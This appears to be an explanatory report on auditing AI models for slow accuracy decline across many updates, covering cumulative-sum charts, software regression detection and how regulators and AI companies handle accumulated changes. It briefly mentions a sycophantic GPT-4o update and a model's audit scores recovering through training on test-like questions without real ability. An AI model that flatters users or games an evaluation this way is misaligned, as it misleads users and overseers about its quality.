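A company that runs many small audits can combine their results in a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. After each audit, the auditor divides the measured loss by its standard error to get a ratio *z*, then updates a running sum:

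*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *z*ᵢ − *k*).

The allowance *k* is usually half the size of the shift the auditor wants to detect quickly, measured in standard errors. Subtracting it pulls the sum back towards zero when the model hasn't declined. The sum also can't go below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline. The auditor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*.

The table shows an invented but typical series for the running example. After each update, the auditor compares the current model with the baseline on 500 new questions, using *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

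| Updates since the baseline | Measured loss | Standard error | *z* | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 points | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.4 points | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 points | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 points | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.4 points | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 points | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.4 points | 1.5 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 3.8 points | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |

The sum passes the limit after the eighth update. A traditional Shewhart control chart tests each result separately and usually raises an alarm only at three standard errors, and none of these results comes close. A limit of 1.645 standard errors would have caught the third result, but it would raise a false alarm in one in 20 audits of a sound model.

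According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, a Shewhart chart takes an average of about 44 results to detect a constant shift of one standard error, while a CUSUM takes about 10. For half a standard error, the averages are 155 and 38. The CUSUM also gives fewer false alarms, about one in 465 results compared with one in 370 for the Shewhart chart. But the Shewhart chart is slightly faster at detecting a shift of three standard errors, so many factories use both.

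The same difference appears in real data on escalator faults and repairs. In *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025), a type of CUSUM had enough evidence for an alarm by the 16th observation. A Shewhart chart never raised one, even with limits sensitive enough to give a false alarm every 50 observations.

A CUSUM can raise an alarm earlier if the model declines faster than expected, but it doesn't get more information out of each question. The eight audits in the table used 4,000 questions, and a single audit of that size after the eighth update would almost certainly have found the loss. A CUSUM also requires new questions for each audit. If the auditor keeps reusing an unlucky set that makes an unchanged model look one standard error worse, the sum will grow by 0.5 per audit and pass the limit at the eleventh audit.

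The ordinary CUSUM is designed for a sudden shift that then stays constant, whereas creep grows. Zou, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*, compared five kinds of chart on gradual drift. The best overall was one that tests for a steady trend with an unknown starting point. Such a chart can also help find the cause, because when it raises an alarm it estimates when the drift began and how fast it is growing, according to *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*. A CUSUM gives a rougher estimate of the start. In the table, the sum was last at zero after the second update, which suggests that the decline began with the third, although it began with the first.

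### Why the reference level must stay fixed

Many monitoring systems compare new results with recent ones. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on changes in online shops' data, describes one version of its test with a reference period that moves along with the data and another with a reference period fixed before the change.

A moving reference can hide creep completely. If the auditor compares each version with the average of the previous three, the difference in the running example stays at 0.6 points however long the decline continues. A fixed baseline would show a loss of six points after 20 updates. A CUSUM has the same problem if its target follows recent scores, because differences below the allowance *k* never add up.

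Even a sophisticated system can miss a slow change. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta looks for software changes that make its services use more computing power. One setting for its advertising servers covers 25 days of data and reports increases of at least 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.003 points a day would stay below that threshold, adding only 0.075 points over 25 days, but would add about 1.1 points in a year.

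### Lessons from small slowdowns in software

Programmers have long known that small slowdowns add up. In *Using benchmarking to guard against gradual performance regressions*, a discussion among users of the Swift programming language, one developer recalls a major project that became 5% faster when the team removed a batch of earlier work, even though tests had found no slowdown when that work was added. Others recommend measuring things that barely vary between runs, such as how often a program requests memory, because a team can then forbid any increase. AI developers rarely have such a precise measure of quality.

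*The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes a form of baseline audit once used by the database company MongoDB. The company compared each test run with the previous run, a run from a week earlier and the last stable release, partly to catch many small losses. An alarm went off if any result had changed by more than 10%. But some tests were far noisier than others, and by one count up to 99% of the alarms were false. The company then switched to an algorithm that looks for points in a test's history where the typical result changed, and had a person review each point it found.

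Change point detection algorithms need tuning. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*, tested 12 of them on data from three large software systems, which experts had labelled by hand. Choosing the best settings raised F1 scores by 28% on average, and the results varied greatly between systems. These methods also mainly detect abrupt changes, so they can't replace a comparison with a fixed baseline.

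Meta's experience shows that very small losses can matter and that a company can find them. Its main system for running web code has about 800 slowdowns a year. Roughly a tenth of these raise processor use by only 0.005 to 0.01% each, but together that tenth would waste about 4,000 servers. Wang, Chow and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* that Meta tests changes before release and also monitors the live system, because the tests can't reproduce its full scale and complexity. The tests correspond to a release gate, and the monitoring corresponds to an audit.

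FBDetect finds such small changes by measuring each part of a program separately. If a part uses 0.1% of the processor and a change adds 0.005 percentage points, that part's use has risen by 5%, which is much easier to see. An AI auditor can similarly detect damage to a single task by scoring that task separately with enough questions. The method doesn't help with global degradation.

In one month, FBDetect's detector for sudden changes marked 3.96 million possible slowdowns in the web system, and filters reduced these to about 200. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of the month's final reports, judging 49 real and 21 false. Since false alarms can remain even after filtering, an audit alarm should lead to another test before anyone changes the model.

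### Confirming the decline and finding its cause

When an audit finds a decline, the auditor should repeat the comparison on new questions and use the second result to estimate the loss. The first result will tend to exaggerate the loss, because samples that overstate it are more likely to set off an alarm. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, requiring both to find a decline cuts the rate to 0.25%, but it also makes a real loss easier to miss. After five updates in the running example, two audits with 2,000 questions each would both detect the loss only about 46% of the time, so the confirming test should be larger. With about 4,800 questions, the confirming test would detect the loss 95% of the time.

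If a single update caused the loss, binary search can find it quickly. Suppose the thirteenth of 20 updates lowered the score by three points. The auditor tests version 10 against the baseline and finds no loss, so the cause must come later. Version 15 shows the loss, version 12 doesn't, and version 13 does, so the auditor has identified the update in four tests. The search takes about log₂(*n*) tests for *n* updates, so 1,000 updates would take about ten.

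However, each test can be wrong. With 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the chance that all four results are correct is only about 58%, and one error sends the search in the wrong direction. Methods for noisy binary search reduce this risk. *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) notes that treating every position as equally likely at first, then updating the probabilities after each answer, often works well. An auditor can then repeat tests near the update most likely to have caused the decline instead of ruling out half the updates after one result.

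A diffuse decline causes a more basic problem for binary search, which assumes that every version before the culprit is good and every later one is bad. *BISCEPTER* (2026) states this assumption formally. In the running example, an auditor who calls a version bad when it has lost more than two points would, with perfect measurements, blame the seventh update. That update brought the total loss to 2.1 points, but it did no more damage than any of the others.

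Splitting the series also makes a gradual loss harder to detect. If a three-point loss is spread evenly across the updates, each half loses only 1.5 points, and detecting that takes about 2,700 questions, compared with about 1,030 for the full loss. If one update caused the whole loss, the half that contains it still shows all three points, so the loss is no harder to detect.

It is therefore often better to run every stored version on the same questions and plot the results. A sudden loss appears as a step, and a loss spread over many updates appears as a slope. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (Maquoi, Bechet and colleagues, 2026) compared binary search with a full scan for finding increases in energy use across 1,932 changes to five Java programs. Binary search required less testing and found most of the trends that a full scan did, but it may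 locate them less precisely. Twenty stored versions of a model are few enough for a full scan, especially if the answers can be graded automatically.

The auditor should also be prepared to find no single cause. FBDetect suggested a cause for only 75 of 217 slowdowns, and developers found six more by hand. When Yoon and colleagues examined 61 real slowdowns that the system had not explained, 28 had no clear cause, most often because a new feature had involved many changes and none of them dominated.

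### Choosing a response

Rolling back to an earlier version is the fastest response and suits a sudden loss from a recent update. OpenAI did this with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Rollback works less well for creep. In the running example, going back from version 10 to version 6 would reduce the loss to 1.8 points, just within a two-point tolerance, and one more similar update would push the loss over that limit. Going back to the baseline would remove the whole loss, but also every security fix and new skill added since.

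A repair keeps those gains. The developer might train the model further on the tasks that declined, or change a faulty system prompt. But a repair is itself an update and can damage something else. If the developer trains on questions too similar to the test, the audit's scores can also recover without the ability behind them recovering. Someone else should therefore check the result on questions the developer has not seen.

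After a repair, the auditor can restart the CUSUM at half the alarm limit instead of zero. If the model is still one standard error below its target, this shortens the average wait for an alarm from about ten audits to six. False alarms become only slightly more frequent.

When the damage comes from many updates, the developer can return to the baseline and retrain it once with the updates worth keeping. The knowledge-editing experiments support this approach, since one large batch did far less damage than successive edits, but ordinary updates may behave differently. The developer also needs to have kept the training data for each update. Measuring the harm from one small update takes so many questions that it is more practical to drop updates that no longer serve a purpose than to look for the harmful ones. The developer can then compare the rebuilt model with both the baseline and the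 version in service.

A company may also decide to accept the loss. If a compressed model costs half as much to run and is one point less accurate, the trade could be acceptable for a shopping assistant but not for software that checks drug doses. The company should state the gain, the largest loss that the audit can't rule out, and which users bear it. The accepted loss must still count towards the total, so a company that accepts a three-point loss might set a new limit of 3.5 points below the same baseline.

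### Deciding before the result is known

People who have spent months on a model will find reasons to excuse a bad result, so the company should choose both the tolerance and its response to a decline before the audit. An alarm can also go unanswered. In 2023, Meta recorded four serious performance incidents in its web system. Its detection system, FBDetect, had detected two of them, but developers did not act in time.

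Under a rule in Chromium's *Regressions to Competitive Benchmarks*, developers remove a change that slows the Chrome browser on certain speed tests if nobody has resolved the problem after one business day. An AI company will usually need longer than a day, but it can also set a deadline, a default action and a person responsible for carrying it out.

The plan needs a separate rule for inconclusive audits, because they will be common. Suppose the tolerance is two points, and the audit uses 2,000 questions with a flip rate of 15%. A model that has truly lost one point will get an inconclusive result about 69% of the time, and so will a model that has lost three. If the plan covers only passes and failures, either model will probably stay in service and keep receiving updates.

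A better rule would pause all but urgent updates and require a larger audit by a fixed date. An audit of about 9,300 questions would have an 80% chance of showing that the first model is within the tolerance, or that the second is outside it. The error budget has to cover this second test from the start. If the result is still inconclusive, it could count as a failure by default where mistakes are dangerous. Elsewhere, a named person outside the development team could decide.

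## How do regulators and AI companies treat accumulated small changes?

Several sets of rules require someone to consider small changes together, but far fewer require anyone to compare the current version with an old one by testing both. A manufacturer can often meet a duty to consider cumulative change with a written argument, so a decline that testing would reveal can go unnoticed.

| Rules | Baseline | What triggers a new full assessment | Are small changes added up? | Who decides first |
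|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical software | The last version the regulator cleared | Changes that could together affect safety or effectiveness significantly | Yes, by judgement | The manufacturer |
| US medical AI with a plan approved in advance | The version without any planned changes, and the last modified one | A significant change outside the plan | Yes, by testing | The regulator approves the plan, then the manufacturer applies it |
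| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system as last assessed | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Not expressly | The provider |
| EU code for the riskiest general-purpose models | The last risk report, or a reference model | A change that undermines the report's conclusions | Partly, through regular updates | The developer |
| Anthropic's 2025 safety policy | The last fully assessed model | A large gain in capability, or six months of improvements | Yes, in computing power and time | The company |
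| UK insurers' risk models | The model at the last reset | A total of minor changes above a threshold | Yes, by arithmetic | The insurer, under a policy the regulator approved |

### Software in medical devices

Many medical devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) for any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in the device's intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply this rule to software.

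The manufacturer should compare every changed version with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), however many versions have come between. If the changes since then could together have a significant effect, it should submit a new 510(k). Otherwise, it documents the change and can release the new version. When it makes several changes at once, it should assess them both separately and together.

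Suppose a manufacturer considers a loss of more than one point of accuracy significant, and each update lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, as in the running example. The manufacturer would never make a submission if it compared each update only with the previous version, but it would make one at the fourth update, when the total loss reaches 1.2 points, if it compared each update with the cleared version.

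But if the FDA clears that fourth version, it becomes the new standard of comparison. The next submission is due at the eighth update, when the model is 2.4 points below the first cleared version. Five clearances in a row would allow a loss of six points. The rule works like Feng and colleagues' Baseline policy between clearances and like a slow version of their Reset policy across them.

The FDA has a chance to stop this each time it reviews a new 510(k). The submission should also describe earlier changes that didn't need their own submission, if they concern features that the first 510(k) covered. But reviewers ask whether the device is substantially equivalent to a legally marketed one, called the predicate, and the FDA stresses that this differs from the comparison that triggered the submission. Unless the predicate is the manufacturer's first cleared version, reviewers may never compare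 that version directly with the new one.

The comparison with the cleared version also depends on judgement. The manufacturer looks for new hazards, changes to safety features and effects on clinical performance. Routine testing must then confirm any decision not to submit, but the guidance doesn't call for running both versions on the same cases. In a webinar on the guidance, officials from the FDA (2017) acknowledged that "significantly" and "major" are subjective and that people sometimes interpret them differently.

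This approach suits conventional software better than AI. Software failures tend to be systematic, so the FDA thinks traditional statistics can't estimate their probability. When nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm, the agency advises manufacturers to judge the risk by severity alone. But for a model that reads scans, a manufacturer can estimate the error rate from test cases, and could support its argument with a statistical certificate.

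Under the guidance, a change that only returns the software to its cleared specification usually needs no new 510(k), so a manufacturer that discovers creep may be able to fix it quickly. Retraining might not qualify, because it can also change much else about the software.

### Plans that the FDA approves in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes before making them. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. A plan describes the changes, the tests each must pass, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that follows it without making another submission.

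The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends tests that compare each newly modified device with both the last modified version and the original, the version without any of the planned changes. Where applicable, the manufacturer should test the whole device after each change and test the planned changes in aggregate. Jha reports in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that the August 2025 version still recommends a comparison with the unmodified device and an account of the changes' combined effect.

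The FDA's 2024 guidance includes a hypothetical example of hospital software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software to reduce false alarms. Its plan requires a significant reduction in false alarms and a detection rate for real emergencies that stays within a fixed tolerance of the original device's rate. The FDA leaves the figures blank. If the original detected 90% of emergencies and the tolerance were two percentage points, the tenth retrained version would have to be shown to detect more than 88%, regardless of how many the ninth detected.

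The guidance also covers several ways a gate can fail. Manufacturers should explain how they will keep developers from learning too much about reused test data, and how they will prevent a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity. If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the tests only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. This makes it harder to resubmit a bad update until it passes by luck.

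A separate part of the plan, the impact assessment, describes the cumulative effect of all the changes. This is weaker evidence because the manufacturer writes it before making the changes. It can identify two changes that might interfere with each other, but it can't show how much accuracy the device has lost after both.

FDA guidance is not binding, but an approved plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have it seized. The FDA can therefore enforce a comparison with the original if the approved plan includes one.

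The law also limits how much small changes can accumulate from one product to the next. A manufacturer that uses a device with such a plan as the predicate for another device must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The modified version can become a predicate, and so the new baseline, only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. For that submission, the FDA does not intend to re-review changes that followed the plan, but it asks for a summary of them and of the device's current performance.

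Regulators in other countries are moving in a similar direction. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national agencies coordinate their rules, recommends assessing planned changes "individually and collectively" in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). Updated software should continue to meet the performance requirements of the previously authorised version. This gives the manufacturer a fixed standard, but unlike the FDA's text, the document doesn't specifically call for tests against both the original and the last modified version. It isn't binding either, and some countries may not accept such plans at all.

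### The EU's rules on modified AI

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many systems used for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Providers will have to complete a conformity assessment before they put a high-risk system on the market, and another after any "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial, much as under an FDA plan.

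The definition refers to "a change" and doesn't mention adding changes up, so a provider could argue that none of 20 small updates affected compliance. The best reply is that compliance is a fixed standard. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions, so a system declared at 90% that has slipped to 84% no longer matches its declaration, whichever update caused the drop. But the provider is the first to judge whether compliance was affected, and the Act does not expressly require it to keep and rerun the original system.

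General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission treats a company's further development of its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, so an update doesn't normally count as a new model in law. Another company that modifies the model usually takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A change that does serious damage but needs little computing power would fall well below that threshold.

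A code of practice from the same month gives developers of models that pose the most serious risks a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and update the report when a change undermines its conclusions. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Regular updates can catch the combined effect of changes that are each too small to draw attention.

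The code also allows lighter assessment of a model that is at least as safe as a reference model. The developer has to show that the new model scores no more than negligibly higher on tests of risky abilities, and that no known difference between the two models increases the risk. The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment. This should prevent a chain in which a developer approves each model because it resembles the last. However, the comparison is designed to detect dangerous gains, so a model that had only become worse at its work would pass easily.

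### What AI companies count

The leading AI companies have safety frameworks that set out when they will test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. Some have counted accumulated gains. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in mid-2025 called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods.

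The fourfold rule works like a comparison with a fixed baseline, the last full assessment. If each new model doubled the effective compute of the one before, no single step would reach the threshold, but two steps together would. Anthropic measured the six months in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect of the improvements made in that period.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates that brought an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. That wording seems to apply to each update separately, so a series of small gains might not be covered. Each company decided for itself whether its threshold had been reached.

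None of these triggers was designed to detect decline. A model could slowly become less accurate, or more likely to tell users what they want to hear, over any number of updates without setting off a trigger.

System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, cover behaviour more broadly, but they usually compare a model only with recent ones. The GPT-5 card, from August 2025, mostly compared each new model with the one it replaced. It included the kind of sycophancy test that OpenAI had promised after the failed GPT-4o update. The main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 and the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. But the comparison leaves out the GPT-4o of May 2024, so it can't show whether sycophancy had been growing through that model's earlier updates. Readers can't reliably fill such gaps by comparing scores from different cards, because companies often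 change their tests between cards.

### How insurers add up minor changes

Insurance has the most explicit rules for adding up small changes. Under the Solvency II rules in the EU and the UK, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It can calculate this amount with its own model if the regulator approves the model. A lower requirement frees money for other uses, so an insurer has a reason to prefer model changes that reduce it.

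Insurers need permission for major changes but can make minor ones under a policy that the regulator has approved. Under a 2015 European Commission regulation, however, a combination of minor changes can count as major and then needs approval in advance. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2024) puts such a combination through the same approval process as a single major change.

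The PRA also suggests that, as a starting point, an insurer add up the absolute sizes of its minor changes, ignoring whether each raised or lowered the capital requirement. Suppose the threshold is 5% and four changes alter the requirement by −2%, +1.5%, −1% and +1%. The net effect is −0.5%, but the absolute total is 5.5%, so the insurer has to apply for approval. It can let two changes offset each other only if it can show why that is reasonable.

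The total resets to zero at the end of each annual cycle, or when the regulator approves a major change. Small changes can therefore still add up over several years. An insurer whose minor changes cut the requirement by 4% a year would never reach a 5% threshold, but after five years its requirement would be about 18% lower.

Two other rules make such a decline easier to notice. British insurers must report their model changes every quarter, and the PRA encourages them to include the running total and the threshold. They must also explain each year why their capital requirement has changed since the last year-end, separating causes such as new investments or a different mix of risks. Each annual explanation covers only one year, but a supervisor who reads five in a row can see the trend.

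In EU law, *Article 246 Changes to the internal model*, as reproduced by Better Regulation, requires an insurer to document its model's results before and after a combination of minor changes that has a material effect. Both sets of results must be calculated for the same date, which keeps changes in the insurer's business out of the comparison.

An AI developer could not simply copy the sum of absolute changes. An insurer can calculate how a change affects its own accounts, but a developer has to estimate the effect from a sample of questions. With 2,000 questions and a flip rate of 5%, an update that has no real effect on accuracy will still appear to move it up or down by about 0.4 points. Twenty such updates would add up to about eight points of apparent change. Comparing the latest version with the baseline avoids adding up these errors.

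### Cost and delay

Innolitics' *PCCPs*, a consultancy's guide, puts the FDA's review of a new 510(k) at 60 to 120 days. A manufacturer that had to wait that long for each update in turn could release only three to six a year, and patients would wait longer for improvements. The FDA's threshold applies to significant effects in either direction, so a much better version needs a new 510(k), while a slightly worse one may not. Changes made solely to strengthen cybersecurity usually don't need one, so urgent security fixes can usually avoid the wait.

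Plans approved in advance save waiting time but not much work. According to Innolitics, a manufacturer still has to do most of what a 510(k) would require. IMDRF says the plans make the first submission more complex for both the manufacturer and the regulator, and that differences between countries can complicate a company's plans. Medtronic, Abbott, BD and Apple have products that the FDA cleared with such plans, but Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* reports that many other companies are more cautious.

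Insurers face a similar constraint. According to Life Insurance International, the PRA expects them to submit no more than one application for model changes a year in most circumstances. One application can combine several major changes, which saves effort but may leave an insurer waiting months to correct a fault it already understands.

Defenders of cumulative rules can answer that ignoring accumulation would be worse, because regulators would have to either review far more small changes individually or leave the total unmonitored. A limit on total change lets most updates through immediately and requires the slow review only when the accumulated change has become large.

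Much of the burden also comes from reviewing updates rather than measuring their effects. Running two versions of a model on 2,000 questions may take a few hours if a computer can grade the answers. A regulator could therefore require companies to run this comparison regularly and report the result, without delaying any update for approval.
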